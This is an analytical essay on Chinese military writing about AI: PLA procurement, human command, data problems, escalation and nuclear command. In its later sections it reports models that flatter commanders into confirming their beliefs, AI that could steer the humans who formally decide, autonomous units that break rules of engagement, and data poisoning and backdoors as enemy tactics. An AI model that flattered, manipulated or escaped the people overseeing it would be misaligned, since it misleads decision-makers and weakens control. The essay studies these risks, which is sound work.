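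Lim links the purges to AI, arguing that Xi distrusts his officers and hopes machines will make up for those he has removed. The two policies may well reinforce each other, but the timing does not fit the theory well. Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, more than eight years before Zhang and Liu came under investigation, and the United States is pursuing similar systems without a purge of this kind. Xi would probably want military AI even if he trusted all his generals. The purges increase the harm the AI could do, because they leave fewer senior officers with the experience to notice that a recommendation is wrong or the standing to reject it.

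### False reports as training data

The purges could also make the AI itself less reliable. Suppose a brigade commander who has seen his superiors disappear reports that 95% of his vehicles are ready when only 70% are. A planning system that uses his report will recommend an operation that depends on vehicles that aren't ready, a quarter of the brigade's total. If developers train the next system on the same records, it will learn that brigades like his are usually ready. Lim points out that the danger depends on the type of system. A model that looks for submarines in sonar data doesn't use readiness reports, but the decision-support tools that might compensate for weak commanders do.

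*PLA Daily* discusses both AI training data and false reporting. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to training data or its quality. The annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Mentions of data fabrication (数据造假) rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first six months of 2026. Terms for false and concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year.

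But he found no article connecting the two subjects, although he tried several combinations of search terms. The articles that mentioned both were about civilian statistical fraud, manipulation by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

Authors may be unable to publish the connection because it would blame the chairman's campaign for damaging his army, or the PLA may not have noticed it. The first explanation seems more likely, and Lim's argument does not depend on the second. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that officers lie about readiness. *PLA Daily* authors know that bad data make bad models. Some PLA engineers have probably connected the two.

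Lim thinks that being unable to discuss a problem in print does serious damage, because an army cannot address a problem it may not name there. This overstates the damage. Engineers can discuss faulty data in classified reports, and an inspector who punishes a colonel for inventing exercise results improves the training data even if he has never thought about AI. The harder problem is that a crackdown on false reports also frightens officers, who may respond by lying more carefully.

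### What the army has asked companies to build

Procurement records are a useful check on the newspaper because they show what the PLA wants to buy rather than what it approves for print. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

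Several requests are for help with decisions. The PLA wanted software to predict political tension and social unrest from news and social media, and a system to help commanders plan their response to "major international and domestic events". Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If each of 80 aircraft needed one decision a minute, the controller would have

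60 seconds ÷ 80 = 0.75 seconds

for each. Nobody can approve decisions in a meaningful way at that speed, so the aircraft would have to do most things by themselves while a human supervised the group. Probasco and colleagues do not say whether these aircraft would carry weapons.

The requests about targeting fit the official doctrine better. American planners divide targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. This suggests that people would still make the decision to attack, using information prepared by machines.

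This is only partly reassuring, because Probasco and colleagues largely left out robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they are saving for later studies, and found no requests for major weapons systems. These are the systems in which a machine would be most likely to choose a target and fire. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice about an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research into lethal drone swarms that could strike with minimal human oversight in urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan.

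A request also does not show that a working system exists. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and the researchers could not tell which of them produced anything that the PLA adopted. Another CSET study examined 2,857 contract awards from the same two years. Awards are better evidence of actual purchases, but they do not show that any unit uses the product. The state arms maker Norinco has, however, unveiled a vehicle powered by DeepSeek that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour, according to The Japan Times.

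### Whether AI might stand in for weak officers

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue in *China's AI Arsenal*, a Foreign Affairs essay, that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it will be overmatched in a fast-moving war. The PLA might therefore use decision-support systems as "alternatives to its weak, inexperienced officer corps". The three writers worry that officers who rely too much on a computer's analysis will misread military and diplomatic signals.

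The idea is plausible, but the procurement documents support it less strongly than the essay implies. The decision-support requests that the researchers quote describe what a system should do. None of them mentions poor officers, and an army with excellent officers would also want most of what they ask for. The motive is an interpretation, and the longer report is inconsistent about how firm that interpretation is. Its summary presents the motive as the PLA's own view, while its conclusions say only that the PLA "may be" interested for this reason.

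Lim replies that *PLA Daily* gives this theory of substitution almost no support, which he takes as a reason to doubt that the strategy will succeed. But the newspaper and the procurement requests conflict less than he thinks. A commander who accepts whatever the system recommends keeps the final authority even though the system has replaced his judgement. The PLA could therefore depend almost entirely on machines without contradicting what *PLA Daily* has published.

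CEPA, another Washington think tank, suggests that the PLA's centralized decision-making could limit what it gains from such tools. A regiment that has to wait for permission from above gains little from receiving a good plan in ten seconds. To benefit, the PLA would have to give junior officers more discretion, which the party may dislike, or let the system act without waiting for permission.

### Orders to move faster

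Xi's own instructions push towards more autonomy. At the party congress in 2022 he called on the PLA to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper then published a series explaining the idea to its personnel, which included *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024). In July 2026 Xi called for more unmanned and AI systems in the armed forces, the same month he told the Shanghai conference that AI should always remain under human control. Officers have to act on a call like that, whereas a newspaper article about the commander's authority doesn't require them to do anything specific.

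The war in Iran gave military writers a new argument for adopting AI quickly. An April 2026 commentary in *PLA Daily* described the American and Israeli campaign as the first to use AI across the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessing results. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that the commentary called AI a "core engine" of change in warfare and its rapid adoption for combat "inevitable". The commentary recommended that the PLA focus mainly on awareness, such as tracking an enemy in real time and predicting what he intends. Humans could remain in command while using AI in these ways, and the stages the commentary listed do not include the decision to strike. But if a commander has no time to check a prediction of what the enemy intends, that prediction can largely determine whether he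 strikes.

By the autumn, some *PLA Daily* authors were treating commanders' habits as part of the problem. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an essay of 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will. A month later, in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, Zhang Xicheng (2026) complained that some units with new equipment still planned by old experience and thought in terms of mechanized war when using intelligent platforms. He compared intelligentization to a quiz question that goes to whoever buzzes first, and called failing to answer the greatest risk, but did not mention the risk of answering too fast.

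Not everyone puts technology first. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 2026) begins by claiming that guns, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through organization, tactics and command. This is an argument for reforming the army around its machines, and it gives commanders a larger role than Engels does.

### How much the promise binds

If human command were a real constraint, it should sometimes stop the PLA from doing something it wants to do, and none of this evidence shows that happening. Kong and colleagues write as though the red lines and the division of responsibility have yet to be set, and the companies' instructions include a system that would leave a controller less than a second per aircraft. The targeting requests do not extend to the decision to fire, but this may only reflect which requests the researchers studied. The PLA could also have strict secret rules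 without outsiders knowing.

The promise may also protect officers' careers. Lim suggests that defending the commander's authority also defends the professional officer corps against both algorithms and political interference. The operational language fits this, and officers have the motive. But nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorization, and Xi's commission would be unlikely to let its own newspaper publish arguments against it for eight years. More likely, the officers' interests coincide with the party's. A party that wants absolute control of its army needs someone in each post whom it can command and punish, and a machine cannot fill that role. Lim counts the assertions only up to 2025. If they dropped sharply after January 2026, when the officers lost their most powerful representatives, the professional explanation would be more plausible.

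The promise is therefore mostly rhetoric, but it does commit the PLA to having a human who answers for what its machines do. It would also make giving an AI one of the many vacant command posts awkward. It does not clearly forbid an officer from launching a swarm that chooses its own targets, as long as the officer takes the blame.

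## Technical failure and general AI in Chinese military writing

PLA writers often discuss in detail how military AI might fail. They mostly describe faults that engineers or trainers could fix, and they seldom conclude that the PLA should hold a system back. The main exception is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the January 2025 *PLA Daily* article on whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

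### Three reviews of the military press

Outsiders know about these writings largely from three reviews. Bresnick's covers articles from 2020 to 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 (36%) discussed military AI. The most recent review, by Wang and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, covers January 2024 to July 2025.

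| Review | Material | Dangers that PLA writers describe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them studied closely | Untrustworthy AI, lack of combat data, poor testing, escalation | Search terms favoured articles on deterrence and nuclear weapons |
| Takagi | About 370 articles from *PLA Daily* | Loss of control, biased or false data, unintended first strikes | One newspaper in one year |
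| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles | Scarce data, untrained users, deception, invented answers | Mostly technical journals, often without the full text |

The reviews seem to disagree about escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought AI and other new technologies could make war between major powers more likely, and Takagi found similar worries. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or about AI that acts beyond human control.

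The choice of sources probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Bresnick searched for seven pairs of terms, six of which combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. People who write about strategic stability are usually worried about it. Wang and colleagues read journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose contributors are trying to improve algorithms. The difference is therefore poor evidence that the PLA has become less worried.

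### Learning war from exercises

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training models. The writers Bresnick studied complained that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy added that the navy keeps some records on paper and seldom digitizes them. Wang and colleagues still found the shortage described in the articles they reviewed, especially for air combat and for underwater warfare, where sensors detect little.

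A made-up example shows how a model can pass its tests and then fail in war. Suppose a model looks for missile launchers among other vehicles and labels 95% of both kinds correctly. In an exercise, 500 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The model flags 475 launchers and 25 trucks, so 95% of its alarms are right. On a real battlefield, perhaps only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The same model will then flag, on average, 9.5 launchers and 49.5 trucks:

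9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

About five in six alarms are now false, although the model is no worse at recognising vehicles than before. A commander who relies on the exercise results will fire at trucks, some of which may be carrying civilians.

Combat also produces data that nobody has labelled. An army may intercept thousands of messages without knowing which are orders and which are bluffs. The writers Takagi reviews point out that deep learning looks for correlations, so a model trained on incomplete or false reports will find patterns that don't exist.

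As remedies, PLA researchers propose collecting more data, setting common standards, and using methods that learn from small samples or reuse what a model has learned on a similar problem. They also propose filling the gaps with synthetic data, which a computer generates. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues examined show the PLA seeking tools to generate, augment and combine data. In August 2026 the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, Major General Zhu, called for collecting huge amounts of combat data and using algorithms to produce the best plans, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

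Synthetic data are limited because a simulation contains only the surprises its designers thought of. Some of the writers Bresnick studied doubted that any amount of data could give a weapon combat experience. This is one of the few technical objections in the literature that better engineering might not resolve.

### Deceiving the machine

Even a model trained on good data can be deceived. An adversarial sample is an input designed to make a model err, such as a pattern painted on a launcher so that the model classifies the launcher as a bus. The planning system then leaves the launcher off its list of threats, and a commander sends troops past it. An enemy can also slip false examples into the training data or hide a backdoor in the software long before the war.

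One article in the Wang review warns that enemies could feed AI systems fake signals, maps and videos, so that AI would change the fog of war without clearing it. In *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, published in *PLA Daily* in December 2026, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan write that deepfakes, polluted data and deceived algorithms have made the fog thicker. They warn that a commander watching a map that works well and updates constantly starts to believe he has a "God's-eye view" (上帝视角), underestimates the enemy and acts on a false picture. They advise commanders to cross-check sources and stay suspicious.

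The journals offer more technical defences, including blockchain records to reveal tampering and "zero-trust" networks, which keep checking users and devices after they log in. But the writers Bresnick studied also worried that an army may not know whether an enemy is already inside its network, in which case an officer has to doubt correct advice as well as false advice.

### Advice that nobody can check

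A neural network can recommend an attack without giving reasons that a person can follow. The Chinese military writers Bresnick studied feared that officers might either ignore such a system, making it useless, or accept whatever it recommends. Accepting its recommendations uncritically, known as automation bias, could lead officers to order an attack because of a software error.

PLA writers give several reasons why an officer might miss the error. The system may leave him in an "information cocoon", where he sees only intelligence that fits the patterns it has found. Large language models hallucinate, stating invented things as fact. AI also makes mistakes that no human would, and Wang and colleagues report a concern that users will overlook these mistakes because they are hard to imagine.

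Sun and Li call over-trust 唯算是从, roughly "obeying only the algorithm". They say that some commanders drift into it without noticing and may end up handing over life-and-death decisions. They want a human to make the final check and to take back authority at once if the system's instructions conflict with the operational plan. This would catch some errors, but it would miss a bad recommendation that fits the plan, and the system may have helped write that plan.

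The usual proposed remedy is training. Proposals in the Wang review include a standard curriculum, a library of worked cases, and sending personnel to large civilian construction projects to practise working with AI. The PLA has long complained that some of its officers cannot assess a situation independently, one of its "five incapables". These officers are poorly equipped to catch an AI system's mistakes, and AI training alone will not teach them to assess a battle.

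### Models that flatter their users

On 9 June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are plainly wrong. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" and blamed training methods and human feedback. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree.

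Suppose a commander believes that the enemy will land in the north, and asks a model to assess some ambiguous reports. The model gives more weight to those that suggest a northern landing than to the rest. More confident, he asks it for a plan to defend the north and gets a good one. His staff test the plan in a wargame run by the same model, and the simulated enemy lands in the north. The plan leaves the south thinly defended. Anyone who checked it would find it sound, because the error is in the commander's original belief.

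The *PLA Daily* article describes much the same sequence in general terms. Flattery reinforces a user's prejudices, distorts assessments and hides alternatives, so the model confirms a choice the user had already made. According to the article, this could happen in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, and lead to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. Training officers to be sceptical may help less with flattery than with other faults, since people rarely question advice that agrees with them.

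A year earlier, *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper by Western researchers in the journal Global Policy, had examined flattery in AI that supports targeting and planning. The PLA writer may have borrowed the idea or noticed that ordinary chatbots flatter their users. The description would also fit a staff officer who flatters his commander out of fear fairly well, but flattery by machines is a safer subject for *PLA Daily*.

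### Repair, restraint and blame

The available evidence strongly suggests that PLA authors more often treat a danger as a fault to fix than as a reason for restraint. None of the three reviews counts how often they do each, so there is no reliable ratio.

Bresnick reports that "at least one" expert explicitly urged caution in using military AI, and he would probably have said so if many of the 59 articles had done the same. He also lists 20 examples of concerns about whether AI is trustworthy. One is a call for restrictions on deploying it, another is a warning against using it in nuclear command or early warning, and the other 18 describe weaknesses or dangers without proposing limits. Even the worried authors seemed to favour building the systems, because they saw them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

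The Chinese writers Bresnick studied took this attitude to testing. They admitted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, but they mostly asked for better standards and test sites rather than treating this as a reason not to field it. Xi gave this approach some support in July 2026, when he called for rigorous, combat-oriented testing and evaluation. He was speaking of combat capability in general, though at the same session he asked for more military AI (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

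Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well but presses on because it expects AI to create new forms of war. One of his sources compares the problems of conventional war to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which had 300,000 horses and no good way to deal with their waste until cars removed the problem. But cars also brought crashes and smog, so the comparison is a poor reason to relax about AI.

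The most common restraint PLA writers call for is keeping humans in charge, which limits how the PLA uses AI but not whether it does. They call for more restraint when writing about the American military. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology warned that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, condemned unrestricted military AI and algorithms with power over life and death, in reply to a question about American operations in Venezuela and Iran. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on American wartime AI that spring. These critics may well be sincere, but their objections to American weapons are not evidence that China is restraining its own military use of AI.

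### Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming on general AI

Rong and Hu asked what happens if a system becomes too capable, whereas the technical articles assume that systems fail because they are too crude. Both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. Hu, a professor who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed an order awarding him a merit citation. By 2020 listeners had played Hu's audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times.

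Hu's article on AGI in *PLA Daily* is futurism, since nobody had built AGI in January 2025, although its English translator says "it is not futurism". But Hu had spent much of his career simulating wars, which makes him a better judge than most of how AGI might affect one. The article filled a page in the newspaper's military forum as part of a long-running column on intelligentized warfare, not as an editorial.

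Rong and Hu argue that AGI would speed up science itself, and so keep producing new weapons and improving old ones. They are responding to the common view that AI is only an "enabling" technology (赋能), which improves existing weapons as a better engine improves a tank. On that view, people will come to see AI as they now see cyberweapons, which proved less revolutionary than many had hoped.

Rong and Hu next consider whether AGI might end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will. If so, a machine that judged both accurately should prevent wars. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce miscalculation, but they argue that wars would continue. Some wars have other causes, and AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable, which adds a new kind of uncertainty. Accurate intelligence may also make leaders overconfident and tempt them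 into desperate gambles. For example, a leader who knows exactly where the enemy's ships are may still be wrong about whether the enemy will surrender after losing them.

Rong and Hu's argument about striking first assumes that swarms of fast, intelligent weapons are easier to launch than to stop. If so, the side that waits may lose the forces it would need to retaliate, and each side knows the other has concluded the same. AGI would also spread more easily than nuclear weapons, and states that fell behind might rush immature systems into battle. The argument is weakest in assuming that AGI favours attack. AGI could also improve interceptors, find hidden launchers or repair vulnerable software, and Rong and Hu don't explain why these gains would be smaller than the gains for attack.

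Rong and Hu also describe a dilemma over firing authority, which they do not resolve. They argue that AGI will deter an enemy much less if humans keep the right to fire, but that giving the machine that right makes people's lives depend on something with no stake in them. They mention an experiment, which they attribute to Cornell University, in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture.

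The first half of the dilemma looks overstated. Nuclear weapons have deterred attacks for decades while humans kept the authority to launch them. Keeping humans in charge would badly weaken deterrence only if an attack could destroy the defender's forces or commanders before anyone could respond. That depends on how fast the attacker's weapons are and how well the defender's forces can survive. An army could therefore ease the dilemma by protecting its forces, without letting machines decide to fire.

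Rong and Hu cite Hinton's doubts about controlling a more intelligent machine, as well as research teams who think that people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. Later, however, they insist that people must keep AI under their control and align it with human values, because people might misuse it in a moment of passion and its training will always leave some bias. These reasons explain why people should want control but don't show that it is possible, which is what Hinton doubted.

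Rong and Hu cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari in a less noticed passage that may be the most troubling for PLA doctrine. Harari argues that computers don't need to send out killer robots because they can get humans to pull the trigger. An AGI that controlled what people read and believed could shape their will to fight. Keeping a human in the loop would then offer little protection, since the AGI could influence that person's decisions without taking away any formal authority. The flattering models of June 2026 are a crude version of such influence.

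They close by asking the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously. Caution here means understanding and studying AGI and strengthening oversight, rather than delaying it. Their top two priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. By the end, they have largely stopped discussing the possibility that the PLA might lose control of its own AGI.

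### What came after the AGI article

The translator found no visible follow-up to the article. PLA writers moved on to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models and connecting sensors to commanders. The article appeared midway through the period that Wang and colleagues reviewed, yet they found little attention to AI beyond human control.

Before Rong and Hu, some of the writers in Takagi's review had predicted in 2023 that AI would upgrade itself at high speed and that only another AI could defeat it. Others thought humans would rule the battlefield until a technological "singularity", when machines would overtake them. Rong and Hu added the question of whether anyone could still control such a machine, and they raised it before an audience of officers.

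No later PLA article devoted to AGI or superintelligence has surfaced, although outsiders could easily have missed one in a journal with limited circulation. The articles that come closest use neither term. In September 2026, Xie Siqiang (2026) of the Academy of Military Science wrote *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's international security conference. Xie warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. The article's starkest warning, that military AI might threaten the world as nuclear weapons do, comes from a UNESCO expert Xie cites. Xie asked for international rules but did not name any Chinese weapon.

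Sun and Li come closer to the problem of control. They warn that units acting autonomously without proper limits might pursue destruction so single-mindedly that they break the rules of engagement or even cross political red lines. In this account, the machine simply pursues its goal, much like the OpenAI models in the July article on Qiushi's website. It has no malice or superhuman intelligence. Their remedy is for commanders to keep intervening at key moments, which assumes that the units will still obey.

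The word "enabling" is also still in use. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (November 2026) sets out to analyse how AI "enables" each stage of an operation. Its summary also credits AI with profoundly changing the form of war, so the word no longer implies that AI merely improves old weapons.

Censorship alone is unlikely to explain the military's silence on AGI. The July article in Qiushi reported Elon Musk's view that AGI might escape human control and threaten human survival, so the party allows the subject in print. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest, confine such questions to classified journals, or leave them to civilians. Lack of interest fits the public record best, because Xi has told the army to judge modernization by combat capability and nobody can yet field an AGI. But the most interesting work in Hu's field is likely to be secret. A PLA wargame in which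 one side had AGI would be much better evidence of his influence than a second essay, and the PLA would have little reason to announce it.

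## Escalation and nuclear command in Chinese strategic writing

PLA writers have written little about AGI, but many Chinese scholars argue that much simpler AI could turn a crisis into a war, possibly a nuclear one. Their argument conflicts with an older Chinese military theory, which holds that China can control escalation and even benefit from it. Some of the most worried authors also want China to build military AI faster.

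### How an incident becomes a war

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, most of them by people in the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that dealt with AI and escalation argued that AI would make escalation harder to control. The review does not show how many officers share this worry, and writers who saw little danger may not have raised the subject.

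The usual argument starts with speed. Ding and Jiang (2025), two scholars at civilian universities in Shanghai, set it out in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*. They expect American commanders to keep the formal right to decide on nuclear use but to follow the machine in practice, partly because they will have little time to reconsider. They cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They also expect commanders to trust the machine too much, because people resent betrayal by a machine less than betrayal by a person, stop checking its output, and assume that the old system's safety checks still exist in the new one. Ding and Jiang point to Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its proposals.

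The system may then misread the crisis. It has few nuclear crises to learn from, and an enemy can feed it forged radar signals. It may also fail to distinguish an attack on conventional forces from one on nuclear forces at the same base. Ding and Jiang add the less familiar worry that engineers who regard China as an enemy will build that assumption into the system, making it more likely to recommend an attack. They raise this worry only about American systems, although Chinese engineers could make the same mistake about the United States.

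AI also lowers the cost of using force. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates a passage whose author fears that autonomous weapons will greatly lower the threshold of war by changing its costs and benefits. Yet a CSET study of 58 Chinese articles from 2016 to 2020 found experts optimistic that AI would reduce the cost of deploying force or using it to send a signal. Both views could be right, because cheap drones make it easier to warn an opponent, so each side will send more warnings that the other could misread.

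An invented encounter near Taiwan shows how these dangers can combine. A Chinese drone and an American drone are watching each other over the sea, and both governments were willing to send them close because no pilot could die. The Chinese drone swerves to avoid a collision. The American drone's software takes the swerve for an attack and jams the other drone's radio link. Each drone has instructions to answer jamming with 10% more power than it receives, and each answer takes 20 seconds. If the two headquarters need ten minutes to find out what is going on, the drones have time for

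600 ÷ 20 = 30 answers

and the last is 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 times as strong as the original jamming. By then it has blinded the radar of a nearby destroyer. The ship's decision-support system learned from exercises in which jamming always came just before missiles, so it advises the captain to fire.

Speed alone did not cause this, because if the drones had answered with 10% *less* power each time, the jamming would have fallen to about 4% of its original strength in the same ten minutes. The result depends heavily on the rules governments give their machines, which Ding and Jiang do not discuss. Destroying a drone also kills no crew, so both governments may find it easier to back down. Unmanned craft could therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous, and the Chinese authors offer no data on which effect is larger.

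Still, the scenario resembles one that worries at least some officials. According to a 2019 story reproduced by The Verge Today, an anonymous Chinese official spoke to the American researcher Gregory Allen about unintended escalation over a drone.

### The older confidence in controlled escalation

Bresnick writes that Chinese military theory treats a crisis partly as an opportunity. According to official PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political goals, and the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* covers controlling escalation at length. On this view, a commander can raise the pressure by a chosen amount, watch how the opponent reacts, and stop when he has gained enough. This requires him to know what his own forces are doing, which autonomous weapons make less certain. It also requires the opponent to understand the signal, which is less certain if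 the opponent uses opaque software.

Beijing's behaviour has often fitted the theory. It cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it did not answer the American defence secretary's calls during the spy balloon incident of 2023. Senior American officials believe that China uses risky manoeuvres near American forces to make the United States change lawful operations. Refusing a call can increase the pressure on an opponent who fears losing control, but it is a much worse tactic if neither side is sure what its own machines will do.

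The scholars do break with the theory, but less than it first appears. Chinese theorists had already become more cautious in recent years, and they were always less confident about controlling nuclear escalation than conventional escalation. Bresnick infers the disagreement and quotes no author who openly rejects the official theory. A PLA scholar could believe both that China can manage a crisis today and that this will be harder once both armies depend on AI.

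The dissenters include researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and others affiliated with the PLA Air Force. But they write in academic journals, which carry far less authority than *Science of Military Strategy*. Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its official approach to crises.

Qi (2026) warns in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that a fast, intelligentized battlefield could move too quickly for human commanders or even "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. Qi teaches at Peking University and was writing in English, largely for foreigners, so the paper is weak evidence of the PLA's views. Xie Siqiang, who works at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, provided better evidence of military thinking in September by warning about runaway autonomous systems in a piece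 for the Xiangshan Forum. If the next edition of *Science of Military Strategy* contained the same warning, the scholars' view would have become close to doctrine.

### Why a smaller nuclear force has more to fear

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on the weapons that would survive another country's first strike, known as its second-strike capability. Its arsenal is growing quickly but is still much smaller than the American one.

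Ding and Jiang argue that AI threatens this capability in two ways. It helps the United States find missile launchers and submarines, for example by combining data from hidden sensors to work out where mobile missiles patrol. It also improves the defences that would shoot down any missiles China fired back. The two effects multiply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that China has 100 missiles, that a first strike destroys 60% of them, and that defences stop half of the rest. The number that get through is

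100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20

If AI raises the share destroyed to 90% and the share stopped to 70%, the number falls to

100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3

A country with 1,000 missiles would still have 30. The first strike could also be conventional. Several writers whom Su and Yuan translate worry that AI will let precise conventional weapons destroy nuclear forces, and an attacker might find such a strike easier to order than a nuclear one.

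In a crisis, the stronger side might then be tempted to strike, and the weaker side might face what Qi calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma. China's pledge makes that dilemma worse. Taken literally, it forbids a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, even one that is destroying China's nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders who saw their deterrent disappearing might not take the pledge literally, and American planners can't be sure that they would.

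A country in this position may move towards launch on warning, which means firing back when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Ding and Jiang suggest that China encourage all nuclear states to give up this practice, because a false alarm could start a war. If China launched on a false alarm, it would also break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) describes a further danger called entanglement. Nuclear and conventional forces may share bases, missiles or communications, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The danger exists on both sides. In a war over Taiwan, China might want to destroy American satellites that help guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also warn of nuclear attack, Washington could conclude that a nuclear strike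 was coming.

Other Chinese authors think that AI changes little here. They argue, in passages that Su and Yuan translate, that poor data limit what AI can find and that the major powers' nuclear weapons would still survive an attack and get through missile defences. The conclusion in one passage is that no major power has a motive to strike first.

The sceptics are persuasive about a deliberate first strike. Even in the worse case above, three missiles get through, and an American president would have to accept the probable loss of several cities. But one of the pessimists replies that it is enough for AI to make a country's retaliation less credible, without destroying its ability to retaliate. That is a good answer about arms races. China can decide to build more missiles because it *might* lose 90% of them, long before anyone in Washington is confident enough to try a first strike.

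Yuan's brief reports that Chinese experts are generally confident strategic stability will hold. But it repeats the 2023 bibliography's conclusion almost word for word and adds no newer evidence in that passage. AI has improved enormously since 2023, so the brief is weak evidence that the experts are still confident.

### Early warning and the decision to launch

Almost nothing is public about the use of AI in China's own nuclear command, as Yuan acknowledges. Chinese authors write mainly about American and Russian systems or about nuclear powers in general.

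Chinese strategic writers describe several possible uses of AI in nuclear command. It could compare satellite, radar and intelligence data to recognise an attack sooner, predict where an enemy will deploy its weapons, protect command networks against hacking, and reroute messages when part of a network fails. The same tools create new weaknesses. In 2019, Luo Xi described a "new trinity" of AI, cyber and nuclear systems, in which software that protects one country's command network can also be used to search for holes in another's.

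False alarms are a particular concern. Su and Yuan warn that people will find it difficult to intervene when an intelligent warning system raises one. They also note that the system's warnings are hard to verify in the real world. The problem is worse for nuclear attack warning than for most military uses of AI, because there has never been a large missile attack for a system to learn from.

Su and Yuan find that Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers generally agree that AI should only assist nuclear command and that humans should make the final decision. Xi and Joe Biden affirmed this principle in November 2024, and it is consistent with the party's insistence on commanding the army. Su and Yuan suggest that party control may itself reduce some of the risks, and that Chinese assessments depend more on politics than on technology.

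The consensus may not last, though. Three of the quoted writers said in 2020 that more autonomous nuclear launchers were technically possible. The obstacles they listed were reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's lack of trust. Better technology could weaken the first and last of these.

Su and Yuan recommend that China talk with other powers about its intentions and explain which uses of AI in nuclear command it considers acceptable. They want companies and other non-governmental groups to join the discussion, and they recommend training for both engineers and policymakers. They also call for rules among the nuclear powers and suggest the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as a place to start.

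Three years later, Yuan goes further, asking the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to turn existing commitments on human control into a common one, and UN-led and other forums to work towards a binding ban on any role for AI in deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also urges Washington to discuss the subject with Beijing through official and unofficial channels, with AI developers taking part. The earlier request for clear limits may be more useful, because a ban on AI in the final decision would still allow AI to produce the warning on which a leader bases that decision.

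### What 140 articles reveal about catching up

Much of this literature is about the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) measures how much Chinese writing on military AI in general focuses on the country. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count words and identify those that appeared next to "USA".

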